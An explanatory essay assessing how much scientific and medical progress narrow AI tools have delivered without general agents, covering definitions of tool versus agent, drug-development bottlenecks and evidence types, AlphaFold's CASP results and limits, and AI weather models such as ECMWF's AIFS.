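# How much scientific and medical progress narrow AI tools have delivered without general agents

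## What counts as a narrow tool and what counts as progress

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) tool performs one kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein or marking suspicious areas on an X-ray. People or a fixed procedure then use its output. A general agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many kinds of task with little human direction. Scientists have used narrow tools for more than half a century. In the 1960s and 1970s, a team at Stanford University developed DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls it the world's first expert system. Today's tools mostly learn from examples instead of following rules that experts wrote. Scientists and doctors use them to predict protein structures, forecast the weather, search for materials and drugs, and read medical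 images.

Some people propose that humanity should keep building such tools but forgo general agents and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every domain. Aguirre (2025) argues for this in *Keep the Future Human*. Humanity would then lose whatever general agents would have achieved and tools cannot. That loss would be small if narrow tools can deliver most of the hoped-for cures, materials and theorems, and large if they stall at steps that only an agent could take over. It would also be small, even where tools have achieved little, if progress depends on something that no AI speeds up much, such as the years it takes to see whether patients live longer. Judging the proposal therefore requires knowing where and why tools stopped, as well as what they have achieved.

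### Breadth, autonomy and capability

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, autonomy is how much it does without direction, and capability is how well it performs, usually compared with skilled people. Aguirre calls these properties generality, autonomy and intelligence, and uses the term "full" artificial general intelligence only for a system that reaches top human level on all three at once.

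Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI systems from 0 to 5 for breadth and autonomy. A breadth of 1 means mastery of a single task, with no transfer even to closely related tasks, and 5 means mastery of every cognitive task that people do. An autonomy of 1 means one task is automated and everything else is under direct oversight, and 5 means no oversight at all. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for breadth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, gets 3 for both when it can operate other software. Waymo's self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for breadth.

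Autonomy alone does not make a system a general agent. AlphaGo chooses its own moves, but people set the game, the rules and the aim, and it can only play Go. High capability doesn't make a system general either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite an earlier taxonomy by Morris and colleagues that places AlphaGo at the 99th percentile of skilled adults and still classifies it as narrow. A tool can beat every living person at its task and still be narrow, because somebody has to build or retrain a system for the next task.

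These definitions leave out systems such as a chatbot that answers a chemist's questions, which is too broad for a narrow tool and too passive for a general agent. The phrase "tool AI" tends to obscure this gap. GreaterWrong's *Tool AI*, a wiki entry, traces the phrase to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive. The example concerns autonomy, so a tool in Karnofsky's sense could be very broad. Aguirre's "tool AI" also includes some general-purpose systems, provided that people keep control of them. The record of narrow tools may therefore understate what a tool-only future could achieve if its rules allowed broad assistants.

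### Four types of system

The simplest type is the single-purpose predictor. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, call it a "computational oracle" and describe its making formally. A scientist chooses a class of models $F$, collects $n$ examples that pair an input $x_i$ with a correct answer $y_i$, and picks a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Training then finds the model $\hat{f}$ with the lowest average loss:

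$$\hat{f} = \underset{f \in F}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Once trained, a narrow tool only takes new inputs and returns predictions. The usual example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. People do the rest. As King points out, they define the problem, select the data and set the measure of success, and they still have to decide which questions are worth answering and which experiments would answer them.

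A predictor can also be part of a human workflow. The model may be no different, but a professional now receives its output at a set point in their work. For example, a radiologist sees the software's marks on a scan, or a chemist gets a ranked list of molecules. The relevant measure is then how well the person and the model perform together. A radiologist may overrule a correct mark or trust a wrong one, so the software's accuracy is a poor guide to the clinic's accuracy.

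The third type uses a language model, a broad system that writes text and computer code, for one job inside a fixed search loop. A person states the problem, writes a rough first solution as a program, and supplies an evaluator that scores programs. The language model proposes changes, the evaluator scores the results, and ordinary software keeps the best ones and prompts the model for more. This cycle repeats thousands of times. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the decisions in such a search into governing (directing the search), proposing (constructing the next attempt) and judging (scoring it), and in a fixed loop the language model only proposes.

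Whether a system chooses its own steps also matters in separating narrow tools from agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, written for software developers, distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code determines the order of steps, from agents, in which the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Wei and colleagues describe the most autonomous agents as systems that form hypotheses, design and run experiments, analyse the results and revise their plans, with people setting only the broad direction. One of their examples is Coscientist, which links language models to internet search, code execution and laboratory equipment.

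Both kinds of predictor are narrow tools by any definition, unlike agents that choose their own steps, at least when those agents can switch between different kinds of task. Fixed search loops also fit the definition, since a person sets the task and a fixed procedure uses the output, but the field has not settled on what to call them. Anthropic classes both workflows and agents as "agentic systems", and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) calls AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's search loop, "agentic", although a programmer writes its instructions, starting code and evaluator. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) grades systems by the outermost feedback loop they can reliably close without a person. By that test, a loop that revises its own candidates based on scores would seem to rank above a merely assistive system.

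The boundary between narrow tools and general agents is also shifting. Ai and colleagues let a full coding agent construct each attempt, running programs and fixing its own errors, while separate software controls the process and evaluates the results. This system could be classed as a tool that contains an agent or as a constrained agent. For policy, the classification depends on whether a rule applies to the whole system or to its parts. A ban on general agents would still allow most fixed search loops, but a ban on broad language models would rule them out because they use such a model to generate proposals.

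Self-driving laboratories raise the opposite difficulty. They are quite autonomous, since they choose, run and analyse physical experiments themselves, but they work only within an experimental domain that people have defined. Such a laboratory is a narrow tool if a fixed optimisation routine picks the next experiment, but it is closer to a general agent if a language model plans the research. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a model's profile changes when developers give it new tools or put it to a new use, so it makes more sense to classify the system in use than the model.

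### From candidate to outcome

A computer can produce millions of proposals, most of which will never help anybody. An AI system's output must go through several steps before it benefits anyone, as a hypothetical drug illustrates.

A company wants a new medicine for high blood pressure that works by blocking a certain enzyme. Its chemists use a predictor to rank a library of a million molecules by how tightly each should bind to the enzyme. The top 200 are candidates, meaning things that an AI system has proposed but nobody has tested. The chemists manage to make 150 of them, and 15 block the enzyme in the laboratory at the concentration the team set in advance. That is a hit rate of 10 per cent, or 7.5 per cent if one counts the 50 molecules the chemists couldn't make. With a laxer threshold it might have been 30 per cent, so a hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test and the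 denominator.

The laboratory result for each of the 15 molecules is a first validation, which means a check of a candidate or prediction against an experiment, a measurement or a proof. Each molecule must still get into living cells, last long enough in an animal's blood to have an effect, and leave the liver unharmed. Blocking an enzyme in a test tube is weak evidence that it will do any of these things.

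Next, other people must adopt M. Managers must pay for clinical trials, a regulator must approve the drug, and doctors must prescribe it. A sound molecule can fail at this stage because a cheap old drug works just as well. Only after these steps can researchers measure whether people who take M have fewer strokes or live longer than they would have without it. Patient outcomes are death, illness, function and quality of life, measured in the patients themselves.

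Suppose the search for a molecule used to take two years, and the steps after it take ten. If a predictor cuts the search to a week, the molecule reaches patients after about ten years instead of twelve. The later steps now take up almost all of that time, so an even faster predictor would barely shorten it.

The steps from a tool's output to an outcome vary by field. Forecasters can check a weather forecast against the actual weather within days. Software can check a formal proof, and a theorem's only outcome may be that other mathematicians use it. It therefore seems fair to count validated knowledge that others can build on as scientific progress. Medical progress must also benefit patients, because a drug or scan-reading tool that leaves them no better off has failed at its purpose, however clever the science behind it.

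### What each kind of study can show

In a blind test, the organisers withhold the answers from those who make the predictions. Otherwise, developers can tune a system to the test, sometimes without noticing. Ai and colleagues describe the same danger in program search, where a search that has access to the evaluator's fixed test cases can fit those cases instead of the task. Its score then overstates how well its programs will do on new cases. A weather forecast issued in advance is blind even without an organiser. Blind tests give good evidence of accuracy on new cases and allow a fair comparison of rival methods. They don't show whether anyone needed the predictions, and a system that does well on the organisers' cases may do worse on the unusual ones that matter to a working scientist.

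A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance. With enough people, the groups are similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the treatment. Ciani, Manyara and Taylor (2022), in *Need for better reporting of trials with surrogate endpoints*, hold that evidence on health treatments should ideally come from randomised trials that measure final outcomes such as survival, but such trials often have to be large, long and costly. For example, if 4 per cent of patients on the usual treatment have a stroke during the trial and M would lower that to 3 per cent, the trial needs roughly 5,300 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A trial of M against a placebo does not test the predictor, since chemists might have found an equally good drug without it. To test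 a tool, researchers must assign patients or clinics to care with or without it, which is practical for software that reads scans but hardly practical for software that searches for molecules.

Because strokes are rare and slow to appear, researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, which stands in for the outcome patients care about. For M the obvious choice is blood pressure. If M lowers it by 5 points on average, and patients' readings typically vary by about 15, a trial needs only about 140 patients per group and a few months. The US drug regulator, the FDA, accepts this surrogate. According to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, many trials with different drugs have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure reduces the risk of stroke, and the agency based 45 per cent of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 on surrogates of some kind. Other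 surrogates have failed badly. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials of 1989 and 1992, in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, the surrogate, but caused more deaths. Small, short trials can also miss harms, as Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) warn in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*. In cancer screening, the number of cancers detected is a surrogate for deaths avoided, and it can rise without any fall in deaths if the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone.

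Researchers cannot randomly assign half of the world's biologists to work without a tool that is free online, so they use natural experiments to estimate its effect. In *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) define these as events outside a researcher's control that divide a population into exposed and unexposed groups. Their example is the minimum price for alcohol that Scotland introduced in 2018. Researchers compared trends in deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland before and after the change with trends in England, which had no such policy. A common method is to subtract the change in the unexposed group from the change in the exposed group. If output rises by 30 per cent in fields that a new AI tool serves and by 20 per cent in similar fields that it does not, the estimated effect is 10 percentage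 points. This estimate is valid only if output in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Craig and colleagues identify selective exposure as a key difficulty, because the two groups may differ in ways that affect the result. Laboratories that adopt a new tool early may also have more money and better staff, and so would have increased their output faster anyway. The sudden release of a tool makes a better natural experiment than its gradual spread, because fewer people can choose when their exposure begins.

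## Blind prediction contests: protein structure

Proteins carry out most of the functions in living cells. Each one is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and most chains fold into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. An enzyme, for example, acts on molecules that fit a pocket in its surface. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but the shape isn't obvious from the order. Computing the shape from the order is called the protein folding problem, and researchers have worked on it since the 1970s.

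Laboratories can also find a protein's shape by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, they purify the protein, grow crystals of it, and work out the positions of its atoms from how the crystals scatter X-rays. Some proteins never form crystals. In cryo-electron microscopy, laboratories freeze the protein and combine images of many thousands of single molecules. Either method can take months or years, and a common estimate of the average cost is about 100,000 US dollars per structure. By 2021, after decades of this work, experimental structures covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

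### How CASP keeps its answers hidden

Since 1994, researchers have tested their prediction methods every two years in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). As *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes, laboratories give the organisers information about their structures before making them public. The organisers release only the sequences, the competing groups send in predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental ones. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest that they judge. In its *CASP17 call for targets*, the Protein Structure Prediction Center also tells laboratories to keep their data out of papers, preprints, conference material and public databases until the predictions are in.

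In 2024, the sixteenth round (CASP16) drew over 128,000 predictions for 101 targets from 110 research groups, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025).

This secrecy keeps groups from tuning their methods to the answers, but a target may still resemble a protein whose structure is already public, and a method can use that structure as a template. A good score on such a target is weaker evidence that the method would work on an unfamiliar protein, so results for targets with and without templates should be considered separately.

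### The GDT_TS score

CASP's best-known measure for single proteins is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. Software lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and measures how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid is from its experimental position. Let $P_d$ be the largest percentage of amino acids that any such overlay brings within $d$ ångströms (Å) of the right place. Then

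$$\mathrm{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and the central carbons of neighbouring amino acids are about 3.8 Å apart. Suppose a prediction for a protein of 200 amino acids places 100 of them within 1 Å, 140 within 2 Å, 170 within 4 Å and 190 within 8 Å. Those are 50, 70, 85 and 95 per cent of the amino acids, and the score is the average, 75.

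A score well above 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. A predicted structure that scores 90 can still contain errors that matter to a chemist. For example, three in ten of its amino acids could be more than 1 Å out of place. GDT_TS also ignores the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the main chain and often make contact with a drug.

### How AlphaFold2 predicts a structure

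DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, entered AlphaFold2 in the 2020 contest. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe the system in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. It first searches databases for related sequences, mostly versions of the same protein from other species. It then lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain.

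The table contains indirect evidence about shape. Suppose position 20 usually has a positive charge and position 85 a negative one, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. A mutation that makes position 20 negative would weaken the protein, unless position 85 also changed to positive. Over millions of years, surviving species tend to have either both changes or neither. Two columns that change together therefore suggest that the two positions touch in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes amino acids that evolve together as a main source of information for the network. Earlier methods also used this signal but extracted less from it.

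The first main stage of the network, the Evoformer, works on this table alongside a second one that has an entry for every pair of positions. When two columns of the alignment change together, the entry for that pair shifts towards "close", and the updated pairs influence how the network weighs the alignment. The Evoformer also combines pairs in triangles, because distances have to be consistent. If one amino acid is 5 Å from a second, and the second is 6 Å from a third, the first and third can be at most 11 Å apart.

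The second stage, the structure module, converts the tables into coordinates. It represents each amino acid as a rigid body, starts with all of them at one point, and then moves and rotates them until they form a chain in space. It also sets the angles of the side chains. The network then refines its output by feeding it back in as input, for three further cycles according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

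Each predicted structure comes with a confidence score for every amino acid, called the pLDDT, or predicted local distance difference test. The test checks whether the distances from an amino acid to its neighbours match those in the experimental structure. During training, the network learns to estimate the score its prediction would get on this test, so it can report a pLDDT even when no experimental structure is available. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and a score above 90 is considered very high confidence. Because the test concerns neighbours, two halves of a protein can both have a high pLDDT and still be at the wrong angle to each other.

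### The jump in 2018 and 2020

Progress at CASP was slow from the mid-1990s to 2016. Predictions improved for moderately difficult proteins but remained poor for the hardest ones, which had no useful template. In 2016, the best team's median GDT_TS, an accuracy score out of 100, was only about 40 on this hardest group. The first version of AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 nearly 90 in 2020. On one of the contest's summed ranking scores, AlphaFold2 got 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1.

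In 2020, the median score of the closest prediction was above 90 across all single proteins, easy and hard. It rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this plateau mainly to experimental error, which for most proteins prevents predictions from agreeing with the experiments much better than they already do. In CASP16, predictions helped an assessor suggest corrections to three experimental structures.

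John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, called the problem of predicting protein structure "largely solved" in 2020. DeepMind has since dissolved the AlphaFold team, Randolph reported in August 2026 (*Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*). Moult told Randolph that the company had picked folding because it could see clearly whether it had succeeded. Few problems in biology come with a hidden answer key and a numerical score, so AlphaFold2's success may be weak evidence of how narrow tools would do on the rest.

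Protein folding researchers also had a large public dataset. Since 1971, structural biologists have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that held about 170,000 structures by 2020. At 100,000 dollars per structure, repeating that work would cost about 17 billion dollars. The AlphaFold2 team trained its network on these structures, then added the network's confident predictions for other sequences to the training data. The experimenters had not collected the structures to train a neural network, but the network would have had little to learn from without them. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits decades of experiments and the gradual development of statistical methods as the foundation for the team's work.

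Two proteins that aphids inject into plants show how prediction can fail when related sequences are missing. *Rapidly evolving aphid gall effector proteins exhibit saposin-like folds* describes both proteins. The researchers entered the structures as targets in CASP15, in 2022, and 162 groups tried to predict them. Two groups got the first roughly right, both using related sequences that the researchers had published earlier. No group got the second right. Its mean score of 12 was the lowest in the contest, where most targets scored above 90. The researchers suspect that no public database contained relatives of this protein at the time.

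General-purpose systems seem to depend on the same data. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that coding agents can now predict structures reasonably well if they are allowed to consult sequence and structure databases, but that their accuracy drops sharply without them.

### Complexes, RNA and small molecules

Many proteins work only when bound to another protein, RNA or a small molecule. AlphaFold3, released in 2024, also predicts the structures of these combinations. It replaces AlphaFold2's structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the noise step by step until a structure remains. For single proteins, it improved only modestly on AlphaFold2, mostly by producing fewer bad failures. On seven CASP16 targets, a public AlphaFold2 server scored over 10 points lower than the AlphaFold3 server. Large proteins remained difficult. Of the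 21 structures or parts of structures for which even the best model scored below 90, 18 came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids.

For complexes of several proteins, CASP scores how well a predicted structure reproduces the contacts between the chains, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing contacts and false ones. Scores rose sharply in 2022, when groups adapted AlphaFold2 to the task. They rose slightly in 2024, to about 0.8, though easier targets may explain part of that gain. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy.

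Antibodies bound to their targets are the hardest complexes to predict. An immune system produces new antibodies within weeks, so an antibody and its target, such as a virus protein, have not evolved together long enough for their amino acids to change in step. AlphaFold2 relies on signs of such paired changes, which are missing at the surface where the two molecules meet. The preprint of *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes over 30 per cent of targets, antibody complexes in particular, as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of these targets correctly. One group did notably better on antibodies by combining AlphaFold with an older method that uses physics to fit two molecules together, though its models were still poor for three of the eight targets.

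Predictions of RNA structure have been less successful. On the 42 RNA targets in CASP16, deep learning did no better than traditional methods, and both failed badly unless a related structure could serve as a template. The predictions usually got the standard base pairs right, which form the double helix, but not the unusual pairs that give an RNA molecule much of its shape. In one typical target, the closest prediction contained none of the six unusual pairs found by experiment.

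Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is a lack of training data. The Protein Data Bank released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, and each one is still expensive to determine. Their explanation is plausible but untested. RNA also differs chemically from protein, and its structures may simply be harder to predict. If they are right, a more general AI system would face the same shortage unless it could make the experiments faster or learn much more from each structure.

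Results for small molecules were mixed. Two drug companies gave CASP16 unpublished structures of drug-like compounds bound to well-studied proteins. AlphaFold3 placed the compounds with a median error of just over 1 Å, far better than a popular traditional program. A chemist choosing the next compound to make would want roughly 1 Å accuracy, so about half of the predictions were good enough. But the test was fairly easy, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite other work in which accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar complexes.

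The groups did badly at predicting how tightly the compounds bind, which matters more for drug design. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.42, so the methods put about 71 of every 100 pairs of compounds in the right order, where guessing would get 50. The organisers then gave the groups the experimental structures and let them try again, but the rankings did not improve, so wrong structures were not the main obstacle for this task.

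In 2026 the organisers turned CASP17 towards these weak areas. As a rule of thumb, they considered a protein that AlphaFold3 models well probably too easy to be a target. Partway through the season, they had released 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026). Average scores from CASP17 will therefore not be comparable with earlier ones, and a fall would not mean the methods had got worse.

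The first placings came out at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side and selects the best of their structures. The leading groups in CASP16 gained their edge similarly, by generating many models and choosing among them. The placings don't show how accurate the winning predictions were, so it remains unclear from them whether anyone can yet predict antibody complexes reliably.

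### Errors in confident predictions

Most AlphaFold users look up a single protein in its public database of more than 200 million predictions, or in the still larger atlas from a rival tool, ESMFold2 (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). They rely mainly on pLDDT to judge how far to trust that structure, and most never see a CASP score.

In human proteins, only 36 per cent of amino acids have a pLDDT above 90, against 73 per cent in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Some of the rest belong to stretches that have no fixed shape, so low confidence there is correct. pLDDT works well for choosing between models. When CASP16 groups had to pick the best of about 8,000 models of a protein, AlphaFold2's confidence scores did better than the independent methods.

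High confidence is no guarantee, though. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold2's predictions with crystal structures and measured how far the central carbon of each amino acid was from its experimental position:

| pLDDT | Median error | Share of amino acids more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
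| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

About one in ten of the most confidently placed amino acids was thus off by more than the length of a chemical bond. Some of these errors extend across large parts of a protein. If AlphaFold2 sets one half at a slightly wrong angle, every amino acid in that half is displaced, although each may be placed correctly relative to its neighbours. pLDDT was not designed to detect this kind of error, but the error will still mislead a biologist who wants to know how the two halves work together.

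A crystal can also distort a protein, so some of the disagreement might come from the experiments. To check this, Terwilliger and colleagues compared 926 pairs of crystal structures in which the same protein had packed into different crystals. The paired structures differed by a median of 0.3 Å, half the error of the most confident predictions.

The results for side chains were similar. Where AlphaFold2's confidence was at least moderate, 20 per cent of side chains pointed a different way from those in the published structure, and 7 per cent clearly contradicted the raw experimental data. The figures for the paired crystals were 6 and 2 per cent. AlphaFold2's errors were just as common among the amino acids that the original papers specifically discussed (53 of 733) as elsewhere. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating a prediction as a very useful hypothesis and confirming any important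 detail by experiment.

Proteins that change shape are also hard to predict. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and a drug may bind to only one of them, but the classic folding problem allows only one working shape per sequence. CASP16 had ten targets that each had clearly distinct shapes. The assessors counted five partial successes, all on targets with partial templates, and a group predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy in only one of the five. In a related test of how a short flexible link between two parts of a protein moves, none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.

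More training data may help with some of these failures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues point to OpenBind, a British project that aims to produce 500,000 experimental structures of proteins with bound molecules within five years. They also expect gains from better algorithms and from combining deep learning with physics, as the most successful groups for antibodies and RNA did in CASP16. All three are ways to improve a narrow tool, but producing OpenBind's data would take a very large amount of laboratory work.

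### Accuracy and benefit

CASP's targets come from laboratories that were able to solve them by experiment, so these structures would have become known without the predictions. Predictions should be worth more for proteins that nobody was going to solve, but the contest cannot check those. A high score also does not mean that a model is right about the part a biologist needs, which may be only a dozen amino acids out of 500. *Functional relevance of CASP16 nucleic acid predictions as evaluated by structure providers* (Kretsch, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratories that supplied CASP16's RNA and DNA targets went beyond the standard scores and judged the predictions for their relevance to function.

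AlphaFold's predictions have already helped some experimenters determine protein structures. Crystallographers often need a rough model of a protein to work out its structure from scattered X-rays, and *AlphaFold two years on* cites cases in which an AlphaFold prediction worked after every model from the Protein Data Bank had failed. CASP does not measure what scientists did with the predictions, so its results cannot establish whether such help has led to more discoveries or to treatments that would not otherwise exist.

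## Daily checks against the real atmosphere: weather forecasting

Weather forecasters can check their predictions within days against measurements from instruments that run anyway, whereas CASP's organisers need laboratories to supply the answers. Weather forecasting therefore met no experimental bottleneck. Like protein folding, it also had a huge public archive for AI models to learn from.

### From observations to a physics-based forecast

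Weather services have computed forecasts from the laws of physics since the 1950s. Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, divides the work into four steps: observation, data assimilation, the forecast model and post-processing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics-based system that most researchers use as the standard of comparison.

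Satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations measure the weather unevenly, with large gaps over the oceans. Data assimilation fills these gaps by combining a previous short-term forecast with around 60 million quality-controlled observations (ECMWF, 2025). The result, called an analysis, is a best estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment.

The forecast model starts from the analysis. It divides the atmosphere into grid cells about 9 km wide and solves the equations for how air, heat and moisture move, one short time step after another. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so the model represents them with approximate formulas. Weather services then correct the output statistically, for example at a station in a valley where the model is usually too warm.

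### How an AI model learns to forecast

Most AI weather models replace only the third step. They learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by running data assimilation on historical observations. ERA5 gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940 on a grid of roughly 28 km.

Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe how ECMWF trained its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The network $f$ receives the state of the atmosphere now, $x_0$, and six hours ago, $x_{-6}$, and predicts the state six hours ahead. To look further ahead, it takes its own prediction as input:

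$$\hat{x}_{6} = f(x_0, x_{-6}), \qquad \hat{x}_{12} = f(\hat{x}_6, x_0), \qquad \hat{x}_{18} = f(\hat{x}_{12}, \hat{x}_6)$$

A ten-day forecast takes 40 such steps, and an error in one step carries over into the next. The team therefore trained the network first to predict single steps, using ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022. They then trained it on chains of its own predictions, up to 12 steps (three days) long, using ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022. Training took about three days on a supercomputer. The model produces a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

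Such a network has no built-in laws of physics, so its forecasts can violate them. An early version of AIFS often predicted negative rainfall. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that turns negative values into zero. Because the layer was in place during training, the rain forecasts also improved.

### Ensembles and the CRPS

Small errors in a forecast's starting conditions grow over time, so a single forecast can't show how uncertain it is. Since 1992, weather services have also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions or model settings. If 15 of 50 members predict rain, the forecast chance of rain is 30 per cent.

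The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For $m$ members $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and an observed value $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |x_i - y| \; - \; \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |x_i - x_j|$$

The first term is the members' average error, the second is a credit for spread, and lower scores are better. If three members predict 20, 22 and 24 °C and the temperature turns out to be 23 °C, the average error is 1.67 and the credit is 0.89, so the score is 0.78. If all three had predicted 22 °C, the average error would have been only 1, but they would have earned no credit for spread, so the score would have been worse, at 1. Too much spread also worsens the score, which would have been 2.56 if the members had predicted 12, 22 and 32 °C. A forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the uncertainty honestly.

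### From GraphCast to daily use

In 2022, AI models began to approach the accuracy of physics-based forecasts. Leading journals published papers on two of them, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, in 2023. Both models produced single forecasts about as accurate as those of the IFS, using negligible computing power. Google DeepMind followed with an ensemble model, GenCast, in December 2024.

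ECMWF tested AIFS four times a day from October 2023. It put the single-forecast version, AIFS Single, into operation on 25 February 2025 and the ensemble version, AIFS ENS, on 1 July 2025. Both run alongside the IFS. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF launched the second version of AIFS, which also forecasts ocean waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). In the United States, the National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live operations in 2025. The National Weather Service shows forecasts from Google DeepMind and a government system, AI-GEFS, side by side on the centre's experimental display.

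Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that both versions of AIFS beat their IFS counterparts on most measures. AIFS errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent lower in the medium range, which extends to about 15 days. For rain and snow the gain is about 10 per cent, which lets AIFS forecast half a day to a day further ahead with the same accuracy as the IFS. By comparison, an IFS upgrade in November 2024 improved medium-range scores by several per cent, and its gain in the ensemble's upper-air scores was the largest from a single upgrade since 2011.

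Making an AIFS forecast also takes about 1,000 times less energy, according to ECMWF. That figure presumably excludes the energy used to train the network and to produce the analysis the forecast starts from.

ECMWF evaluated its own model here, but the forecasts are public, so anyone can check them against the same weather. A committee of its member states also found that AI forecasts lead for many variables and change less from one run to the next. The reason for the lead is less clear. Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, shows that errors grow more slowly in AIFS than in the IFS, apparently in connection with heavy rain and snow. The network may do better because it smooths out small-scale details that nobody can predict, or because it has smaller systematic errors in these situations.

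### Smoothing and weak winds

Smoothing a forecast lowers its average error but also makes its storms too weak. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm's strongest winds could strike either of two towns, the model will tend to predict moderately strong winds in both.

Two days before Storm Éowyn hit Ireland and Britain in January 2025, AIFS Single placed the strongest winds more accurately than the IFS did, but its maximum was 33 metres per second instead of 46. Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts*, found that for both Éowyn and Storm Amy, which struck that October, AIFS captured the tracks and the large-scale shape of the fronts well but blurred sharp gradients and underestimated extreme winds. The ensemble version was more realistic but still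 had the same problem.

AIFS's coarser grid probably contributes, with a spacing of about 31 km against 9 km for the IFS. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the IFS "indispensable" for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system.

Forecasting ordinary winds can be a problem too. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared the two ECMWF ensembles with wind measurements from 9,246 stations between mid-September and the end of November 2025. The uncorrected AIFS ensemble's CRPS was about 4 per cent worse than the IFS ensemble's at all lead times. Both did worse than a simple baseline made from each station's 50 most recent observations, partly because a grid cell can't reproduce conditions at a single mast.

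Kocsis and Baran then corrected each ensemble statistically, using its errors over the previous 60 days. This made both much better and removed most of the difference between them. With the better correction method, the IFS was significantly better only for the first four days and on day 15. The study covers 79 days of one season. An earlier comparison by ECMWF researchers, over eight months of 2024, found that AIFS forecast wind better across the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere. A wind farm that corrects its forecasts would lose little accuracy by using AIFS, but one that uses uncorrected forecasts might do better with the IFS.

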